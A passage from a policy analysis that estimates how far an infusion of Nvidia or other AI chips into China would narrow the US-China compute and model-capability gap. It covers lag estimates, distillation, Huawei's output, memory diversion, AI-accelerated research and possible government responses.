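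The measured lag of five months implies a c of only about a fifth. This lower figure also reflects concentrated chips and distillation, so it describes the past relationship between the two lags and is not a law. The higher figure rests on one pair of models, which is weak evidence, especially since the compute for a training run excludes the compute spent on earlier experiments.

With c between a fifth and a half, three million H100e would shorten the capability lag by at most one to two and a half months. By the end of 2028, when the infusion shortens the compute lag by only three months, it would shorten the capability lag by about two to six weeks. Kimi K3's release alone cut the measured lag by nearly three months, so the effect of even a large infusion could easily be hidden by ordinary variation between releases.

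Giving all the chips to one developer could achieve more. Even if OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, a Chinese company with three million H100e would have a little under half as much. The licensed sales of 2026 instead spread the chips over several companies, but 10,000 H200s are enough to supply half of GPT-5's estimated training compute in 100 days.

### From delivery to a released model

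New chips take months to produce a better model. Cottier and Bye assume that four months pass between the sale of Huawei's chips and their deployment. A large pretraining run might then take three months, and reinforcement learning, testing and release another two. These last two figures are assumptions, but the total of nine months is plausible.

It could be quicker for a company that already has a powered building and uses Nvidia's software, which might install H200s in a month and release a model after five. It could also use the chips to improve a model it had already pretrained. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, the model on which it built R1. But an unfinished data centre or a failed training run could stretch the total to 14 months.

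Meanwhile the leader keeps adding chips. With a half-life of h months, the share of the compute narrowing that has gone after t months is

1 − 2^(−t/h)

The table uses the half-lives from the three cases for American growth, which are 13, 9 and 8 months.

| Time from delivery to release | Gone with low US growth | Gone with middle US growth | Gone with high US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 23% | 32% | 36% |
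| 9 months | 37% | 51% | 55% |
| 14 months | 51% | 67% | 71% |

In the middle case, half of the infusion's effect on relative compute is gone by the time the first model appears. After a delivery of three million H100e, the ratio itself returns to its old value a few weeks before a model that took nine months would come out. Anyone judging by the models would see China gaining just after its relative compute had returned to its old level.

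American models released in the same month also rely on chips that arrived months earlier, so the model itself does not lose half its benefit in this way. If both countries take nine months to go from receiving chips to releasing a model, the capability gap narrows nine months late but by nearly the full amount, and the narrowing then fades as it did for compute. The effect shrinks only if Chinese companies take longer than American ones. If they take three months longer, the infusion loses about a fifth of its effect on the lag.

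### The nine-month estimate from DeepSeek

In November 2026 several articles reported that the lag could grow to nine months. The figure comes from The Information's account of internal discussions at DeepSeek in October. As Parekh relays it, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the lag might grow from between three and six months to nine if Chinese developers could no longer distil American models at all.

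That condition is easy to miss in accounts of the estimate. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions the nine months in a headline that also names export controls and China's still-maturing chips. Parekh states the condition in his text, but his opening animation shows the gap growing to nine months as smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all go dark. DeepSeek's researchers were estimating the effect of losing distillation alone.

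The estimate came after OpenAI and Anthropic began to police distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious. But nobody has published how the DeepSeek researchers arrived at nine months. Their starting range of three to six months matches the one in DeepSeek's April paper, which was lower than CAISI's result for the model in that paper.

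If the estimates are taken at face value, ending distillation would add three to six months to the lag, more than the one to two and a half months that three million H100e would remove. Both estimates are rough, and the two effects may not simply add together, since a developer that can no longer distil would need more compute to generate its own training data.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China was six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because of limited computing power and not a lack of talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He may be right, but he has an obvious reason to blame chips because his company is short of them.

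### Separating chips from borrowed methods

The clearest evidence would come from a change in compute while everything else stayed the same. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, and American companies' defences against distillation didn't change, then whether the companies that received the chips improved would be a fairly good test of the effect of compute. Comparing them with companies that received none would make the test stronger.

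The actual events of late 2026 are harder to interpret because they came close together. Distillation became harder in September, and the rule on rented chips followed in November. Timing may help a little in telling their effects apart. Developers mostly use outputs from other models in the later stages of training, so the effect of losing them could show within a few months. A developer that loses rented chips when the rule's grace period ends in February might first finish work already under way, and the effect would then show from about July.

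Comparing companies may be more useful. ByteDance has forbidden its researchers to distil rivals' models since 2023, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly told them, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill". ByteDance also has plenty of chips. If its models fell well behind those of companies that distilled but had less compute, that would suggest distillation matters more than chips. If its models kept up after rivals lost access to American outputs, compute would look more important. Epoch AI's ECI scores to August 2026 include no ByteDance models, so they can't yet be used to test this.

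Compute in the final training run is, on its own, a poor guide to a model's capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Qwen3-Max used more than three times the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking, yet the two models score about the same. Researchers would also need to know how much compute went into experiments and how much of the training data came from American models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The division is useful for predicting how far China would get if American developers slowed down. It does not isolate chips, however, because smuggled compute and distillation both fall in the American part while Huawei's chips fall in the homegrown part.

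### Unreleased models

CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models, and the strongest American models may not be public. Epoch AI's scores to August do not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and which CFR says performed much better than its predecessors. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026).

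If the best unreleased American model is three months ahead of the best public one, a measured lag of five months is really eight. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, which would reduce that figure. The measured lag can also shrink without any Chinese progress if American companies wait longer before releasing a model. If that happened soon after an infusion of chips, the smaller lag could easily be misattributed to the chips.

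## Test whether the infusion changes either side's growth

The scenarios assume that after an infusion, both states add as many chips as they would have without it. A one-time delivery can permanently change the gap only if that assumption is wrong by a wide margin.

In the middle case, the American stock grows about 2.2-fold a year. An infusion of three million H100e would have to grow to 6.6 million after one year and 14.5 million after two to stay the same size relative to American compute. Allowing for retirements, each infused chip would have to lead to new ones at a rate of g_L + d, or about 0.94 a year. Keeping the overall ratio at 5.3 is harder because the rest of China's stock is falling behind too. China would need about 9 million H100e in 2027 beyond what its own factories make, or three for every chip in the infusion.

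Lasting parity would require China to add as much compute each year as the United States. Chinese output would have to grow 5.3-fold a year from 600,000 H100e in 2026 to match American additions in 2030. In the middle case, it grows 1.9-fold a year. Even if American spending stayed flat, Chinese output would have to grow 3.3-fold a year.

### Whether imports slow Huawei down

Nvidia argues that refusing to sell to China builds up its rivals. Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has also said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the export controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants", according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). If Huawei grew because Nvidia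 left, an infusion of Nvidia chips might take back some of Huawei's orders and engineers' attention. China would then have more chips now but later make fewer of its own than it otherwise would.

Huawei seems to have taken the market in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports a claim by Huawei's Eric Xu that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia sold only about 100,000 licensed H200s in the quarter to October, while Huawei is expected to make an average of 375,000 chips a quarter in 2026. But market share is a poor measure of whether denial made Huawei grow. Both governments are keeping Nvidia's chips out, so Huawei would lead the market even if its output had not grown.

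More orders raise output only if a company has spare capacity, and Huawei had none in 2026. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that domestic chips still could not fully replace H200s. Huawei had been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), before it postponed its overseas sales in September. The postponement suggests that Huawei was not short of orders.

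McGuire blames controls on chipmaking equipment for Huawei's low output, and Epoch AI blames the supply of memory. If either is right, imported chips add to Chinese production instead of replacing it. The Institute for Progress reached the same conclusion in December 2025. Earlier sales are consistent with this, since Huawei's shipments rose from about 500,000 in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 even though Nvidia and AMD had sold about 1.5 million export-grade chips to China up to April 2025. But Huawei was drawing on stockpiled parts in those years, so its growth is only modest evidence of what would happen when it has to rely on Chinese memory.

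Denial may still have pushed China to invest. CSIS describes a Huawei programme to remove American components from its whole supply chain, and an alleged prototype lithography machine that was supposed to reach volume manufacturing by 2027. Epoch AI now thinks China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely before 2030. China's motive for building them comes from the controls on equipment, which would remain if Washington sold it finished chips.

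Beijing evidently thinks imports could do harm, since it has held back most H200s even though Chinese companies want them. When it earlier refused the weaker H20, McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks less convincing now that Beijing has also restricted the better chips Washington approved. Technopolis News reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry.

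The most likely reason to protect orders for a company that is already sold out is to encourage investment. CXMT earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM, so its willingness to build HBM lines may depend on how many Chinese AI chips it expects to supply in 2029. Nobody has measured this effect, but even a small one could matter. If an infusion of three million H100e slowed Chinese output growth from 1.9-fold to 1.83-fold a year, China would have no more compute at the end of 2030 than if it had refused the chips. If growth fell to the low case of 1.4-fold, China would be worse off by the end of 2029.

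The same arithmetic limits Nvidia's argument. Even if denial sped up Chinese production from the middle case to the high one, the American stock would still be 28 times China's in 2030. Huawei's growth matters a good deal to Nvidia's future sales, but much less to whether China catches up this decade.

### Whether chips for China leave fewer for American buyers

An infusion could also narrow the gap by slowing the leader. The January 2026 rule forbids exports that delay American orders but doesn't explain how to identify them. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) offers a method that treats chips already in a warehouse separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

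For chips in stock, the test is whether any American customer would buy them at the price offered to China. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and the evidence on demand is mixed. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests few buyers wanted them. But the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour over 2025. The $27,000 price offered to China was below online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, although large American buyers may already get bigger discounts. IFP calls the public evidence of diversion weak and lists the order and price data that officials should demand from exporters.

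For new production, diversion requires three things to be true:

- The H200 shares at least one input with chips that Americans want.
- That input is scarce.
- American chips would otherwise have used it.

IFP finds that all three conditions very probably held in 2026. The H200 and Nvidia's B200 use the same eight-layer memory stacks, so Nvidia can move stacks between them without asking its suppliers to change anything. Newer chips need different stacks, but two of the three big memory makers produce the layers for both kinds with the same process. All three memory makers had sold out their 2026 capacity, and TSMC had said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. There is also some evidence for the third condition, which is usually the hardest to prove. In March 2026, while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity to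 its Rubin chips for American customers.

An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight, so 100,000 H200s use as many stacks as 75,000 B200s. Each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, so America loses at most 1.7 H100e for every one that China gains. This maximum assumes that memory supply cannot expand and that the lost chips would all have gone to American AI companies. IFP notes that if Nvidia outbid Apple for factory capacity, the shortage would affect phones and laptops instead.

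At that maximum rate, three million newly made H200s would have left the United States with 5.1 million fewer H100e in 2026 and brought the ratio down to 4.6 instead of 5.3. By 2030, the missing chips would be only about 0.3 per cent of the American stock.

Diversion could slow the leader for longer only if the sales continued. If every H200 sold in 2027 displaced American chips at the same rate, China would need 6.6 million of them to hold the ratio at 5.3, instead of about 9 million. That reduction is substantial, but it depends on further sales, and American objections to them would probably grow. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of memory, enough to support about five H100e at the performance Epoch AI expects from Nvidia's chips in 2028. Unless memory has become plentiful by then, each H200 made for China could deprive American buyers of five times as much computing power as China gained.

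The amounts involved have been small. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, which deprived the United States of at most 425,000 H100 equivalents, less than it adds in a week.

### Whether extra compute pays for more compute

AI companies can use the revenue from their chips to buy more chips. Todd describes this loop among the leading companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. An infusion might start a similar loop in China.

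We can estimate whether the loop would be strong enough to keep the infusion from fading. Each chip's revenue would have to buy 0.94 new chips a year, along with the data centre capacity to house them. Chips cost $27,000 each and make up a little over half the cost of a data centre, so this would take about $48,000. An H200 rented out at $4.00 an hour for every hour of the year earns about $35,000, which is about a quarter too little even before electricity and staff costs.

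That calculation also depends on the owner being able to buy more H200s, which a one-time infusion rules out. The owner would have to buy Huawei's 950DT instead, which costs $37,000, or about $73,000 per H100e. Huawei cannot fill its existing orders, so extra money would mostly raise prices until new memory factories opened.

McGuire reports that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and that Goldman Sachs expected this to rise to nine times by 2027. His main explanation is that Chinese companies cannot get the chips. If he is right, the chip shortage is holding back China's spending, so the revenue from an infusion would do little to speed the growth of its compute.

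The feedback that Huawei gets from developers is another possible source of growth, because better software makes every Huawei chip already installed do more work. To compare this with American growth, suppose the useful output of China's entire stock rises once by a factor f. This offsets

ln(f) / g_L

years of the leader's growth. Raising the 910C from the 60 per cent of an H100 that DeepSeek measured to its rated 76 per cent would be a 1.27-fold improvement, worth less than four months of American growth in the middle case. Epoch AI notes that the choice of software for serving a model can change a chip's output more than tenfold. A full tenfold gain would be worth nearly three years, but only if China had started with the worst software, American companies had gained nothing in the meantime, and all of China's chips had benefited.

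An infusion of Nvidia chips would probably weaken this feedback, because Chinese developers would use Huawei's chips less and their experience would improve Nvidia's software instead. An infusion of HBM would have the opposite effect, because it would put more Ascend chips into use and bring Huawei more reports of faults. For a government that cares about growth after the delivery, HBM may therefore be worth more than its H100e count suggests.

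Developers could also use the extra compute to help design better chips. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in four-bit arithmetic. Its processor dies have about twice the area, and the remaining factor of about 3.2 comes from transistor density, circuit design, clock speed and power. Design tools cannot make SMIC print smaller transistors, so better design could gain less than that. Even a 3.2-fold gain across the whole stock would offset only about eighteen months of American growth, and new designs improve only the chips that Huawei has yet to make.

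### Whether a brief gain in research can last

If a few months of extra compute let Chinese researchers find better methods, they would keep those methods after the chips wore out and the compute advantage faded. The gain could even grow if better models then sped up the next round of research.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively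 attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic's own figures also support a speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in a private company document.

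Separating the inputs to research helps show how this affects the value of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its methods. Researchers improve the methods by combining labour with compute for experiments. In her simple version the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. She estimates that doubling overall progress then takes roughly a tenfold increase in effective labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

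An infusion of three million H100e would raise China's compute by 65 per cent. If human researchers supplied the labour, the square-root rule implies that discovery would speed up by about 29 per cent at first. If AI models running on the same chips supplied it, labour would grow in proportion to compute and discovery would speed up by the full 65 per cent. Automation therefore increases the value of both the infusion and the American advantage. With 5.3 times China's compute, the United States would make discoveries 2.3 times as fast as China under the first assumption and 5.3 times as fast under the second.

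Both are simplifications. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's results rule out the view that a shortage of experiment compute would block any large speed-up, but that a shortage could still limit progress later. If it does, the side with fewer chips would probably reach that limit sooner.

Timing could decide the outcome if two developers were almost level. Suppose that once models reach a certain ability, research goes twice as fast as before, and its speed doubles again every six months as the models improve. Suppose also that an infusion moves the Chinese developer forward by two months, near the top of the range estimated earlier. The table shows the gap in months of ordinary progress, where one month is the progress a developer made in a month before AI sped up research.

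| | One month apart at first | Five months apart at first |
|---|---|---|
| First to reach the threshold without the infusion | US developer | US developer |
| First to reach it with the infusion | Chinese developer, by one month | US developer, by three months |
| Gap one year after the first one reaches it | China ahead by 8 | US ahead by 20 |
| Gap after two years | China ahead by 30 | US ahead by 81 |

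In the one-month case, the infusion determines who leads, and the Chinese lead keeps growing after most of the infusion's effect on relative compute has faded. In the five-month case, the infusion still helps China, because without it the American lead after two years would be 122 months. But the American developer benefits from the same feedback first, so the capability gap still widens.

The one-month example also assumes that both developers do research equally fast at the same level of ability. If the American developer were 20 per cent faster because it had more chips, it would retake the lead six months after the Chinese developer reached the threshold. If it were 2.3 times as fast, as the square-root rule implies for the two countries' stocks of compute, it would retake the lead in less than two months. A Chinese developer could keep a narrow lead only if it had nearly as much compute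 as its closest rival. China might achieve this by giving the whole infusion to one company.

The five-month example looks more like 2026, when the measured lag was about five months at midyear and METR found the speed-up at an American company. If American developers kept progressing twice as fast while Chinese developers had no speed-up, the lag would grow by half a month every month and cancel the benefit of the infusion within five months. That had not happened by July, when Kimi K3 trailed by only 4.4 months. Chinese developers may have had a similar speed-up, or they may have kept pace by copying American methods and outputs, which would not help a developer that had taken the lead.

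### How governments might respond

If the compute gap visibly narrows, Washington has a reason to tighten controls, and losing a growing supply can set China back more than a single delivery helps it. Before the November 2026 rule on rented chips, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would rent 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. In the middle case, China would have about 7.0 million H100e by then with those rentals and no infusion, compared with 6.8 million with an infusion of three million and no rentals. If a large sale of chips provoked a complete ban on rentals, China would be slightly worse off within a year, and the shortfall would grow after that if rentals would otherwise have kept growing.

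Tighter controls could also send more chips to American buyers. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News. At $16,000 per H100e, that is 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e, or somewhat less because the revenue includes networking equipment. Nvidia's interim chief executive said a backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. If so, many of the chips that would have served Chinese customers in Southeast Asia will go to other buyers, mostly American.

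Controls might come too late to affect the narrowing of the compute gap that prompted them. Smuggled chips are harder to detect than licensed sales, and CSIS warns that the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. By then, the gap could already have reopened.

Faster building in the United States would make little difference at first. To restore the old ratio immediately after an infusion of 3 million H100e, the United States would need another 26 million, more than it added in 2026, and shortages of memory and factory capacity make that impossible. Increasing American additions in 2027 by a more realistic 10% would restore the old ratio only about three weeks sooner. The extra building would matter more if it continued, because it would raise the leader's growth rate.

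A slowdown by the leader would have a much larger effect than the infusion. Brinsa reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. If American companies only replaced retired chips in 2027 and then resumed their buildout a year late, the compute ratio in 2030 would be 21 with the infusion, instead of 45. Without the infusion, the same slowdown would bring the ratio to 23.

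Parity would require a long halt in American chip installation. If the American stock stayed at 40 million H100e and Chinese production kept growing 1.9-fold a year, China would catch up in the spring of 2032. The infusion would bring that date forward by about three weeks. A voluntary halt of more than five years seems very unlikely, particularly if one company's restraint leaves more chips for its competitors. Training new models more slowly while still installing chips would not change the compute ratio.

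A negotiated freeze on both sides is the only case in which a single delivery could permanently change the ratio without changing either country's growth rate. If an agreement capped each country's stock at its current level and allowed only replacements, a ratio of 5.3 would stay at 5.3, still far from parity. China would need about a million H100e a year to replace its retired chips, which its own factories could roughly supply from 2027. Both governments would have a strong interest in when the stocks were counted. China would want the chips delivered before the cap took effect, and the United States would want to delay the delivery or exclude it from China's allowance.
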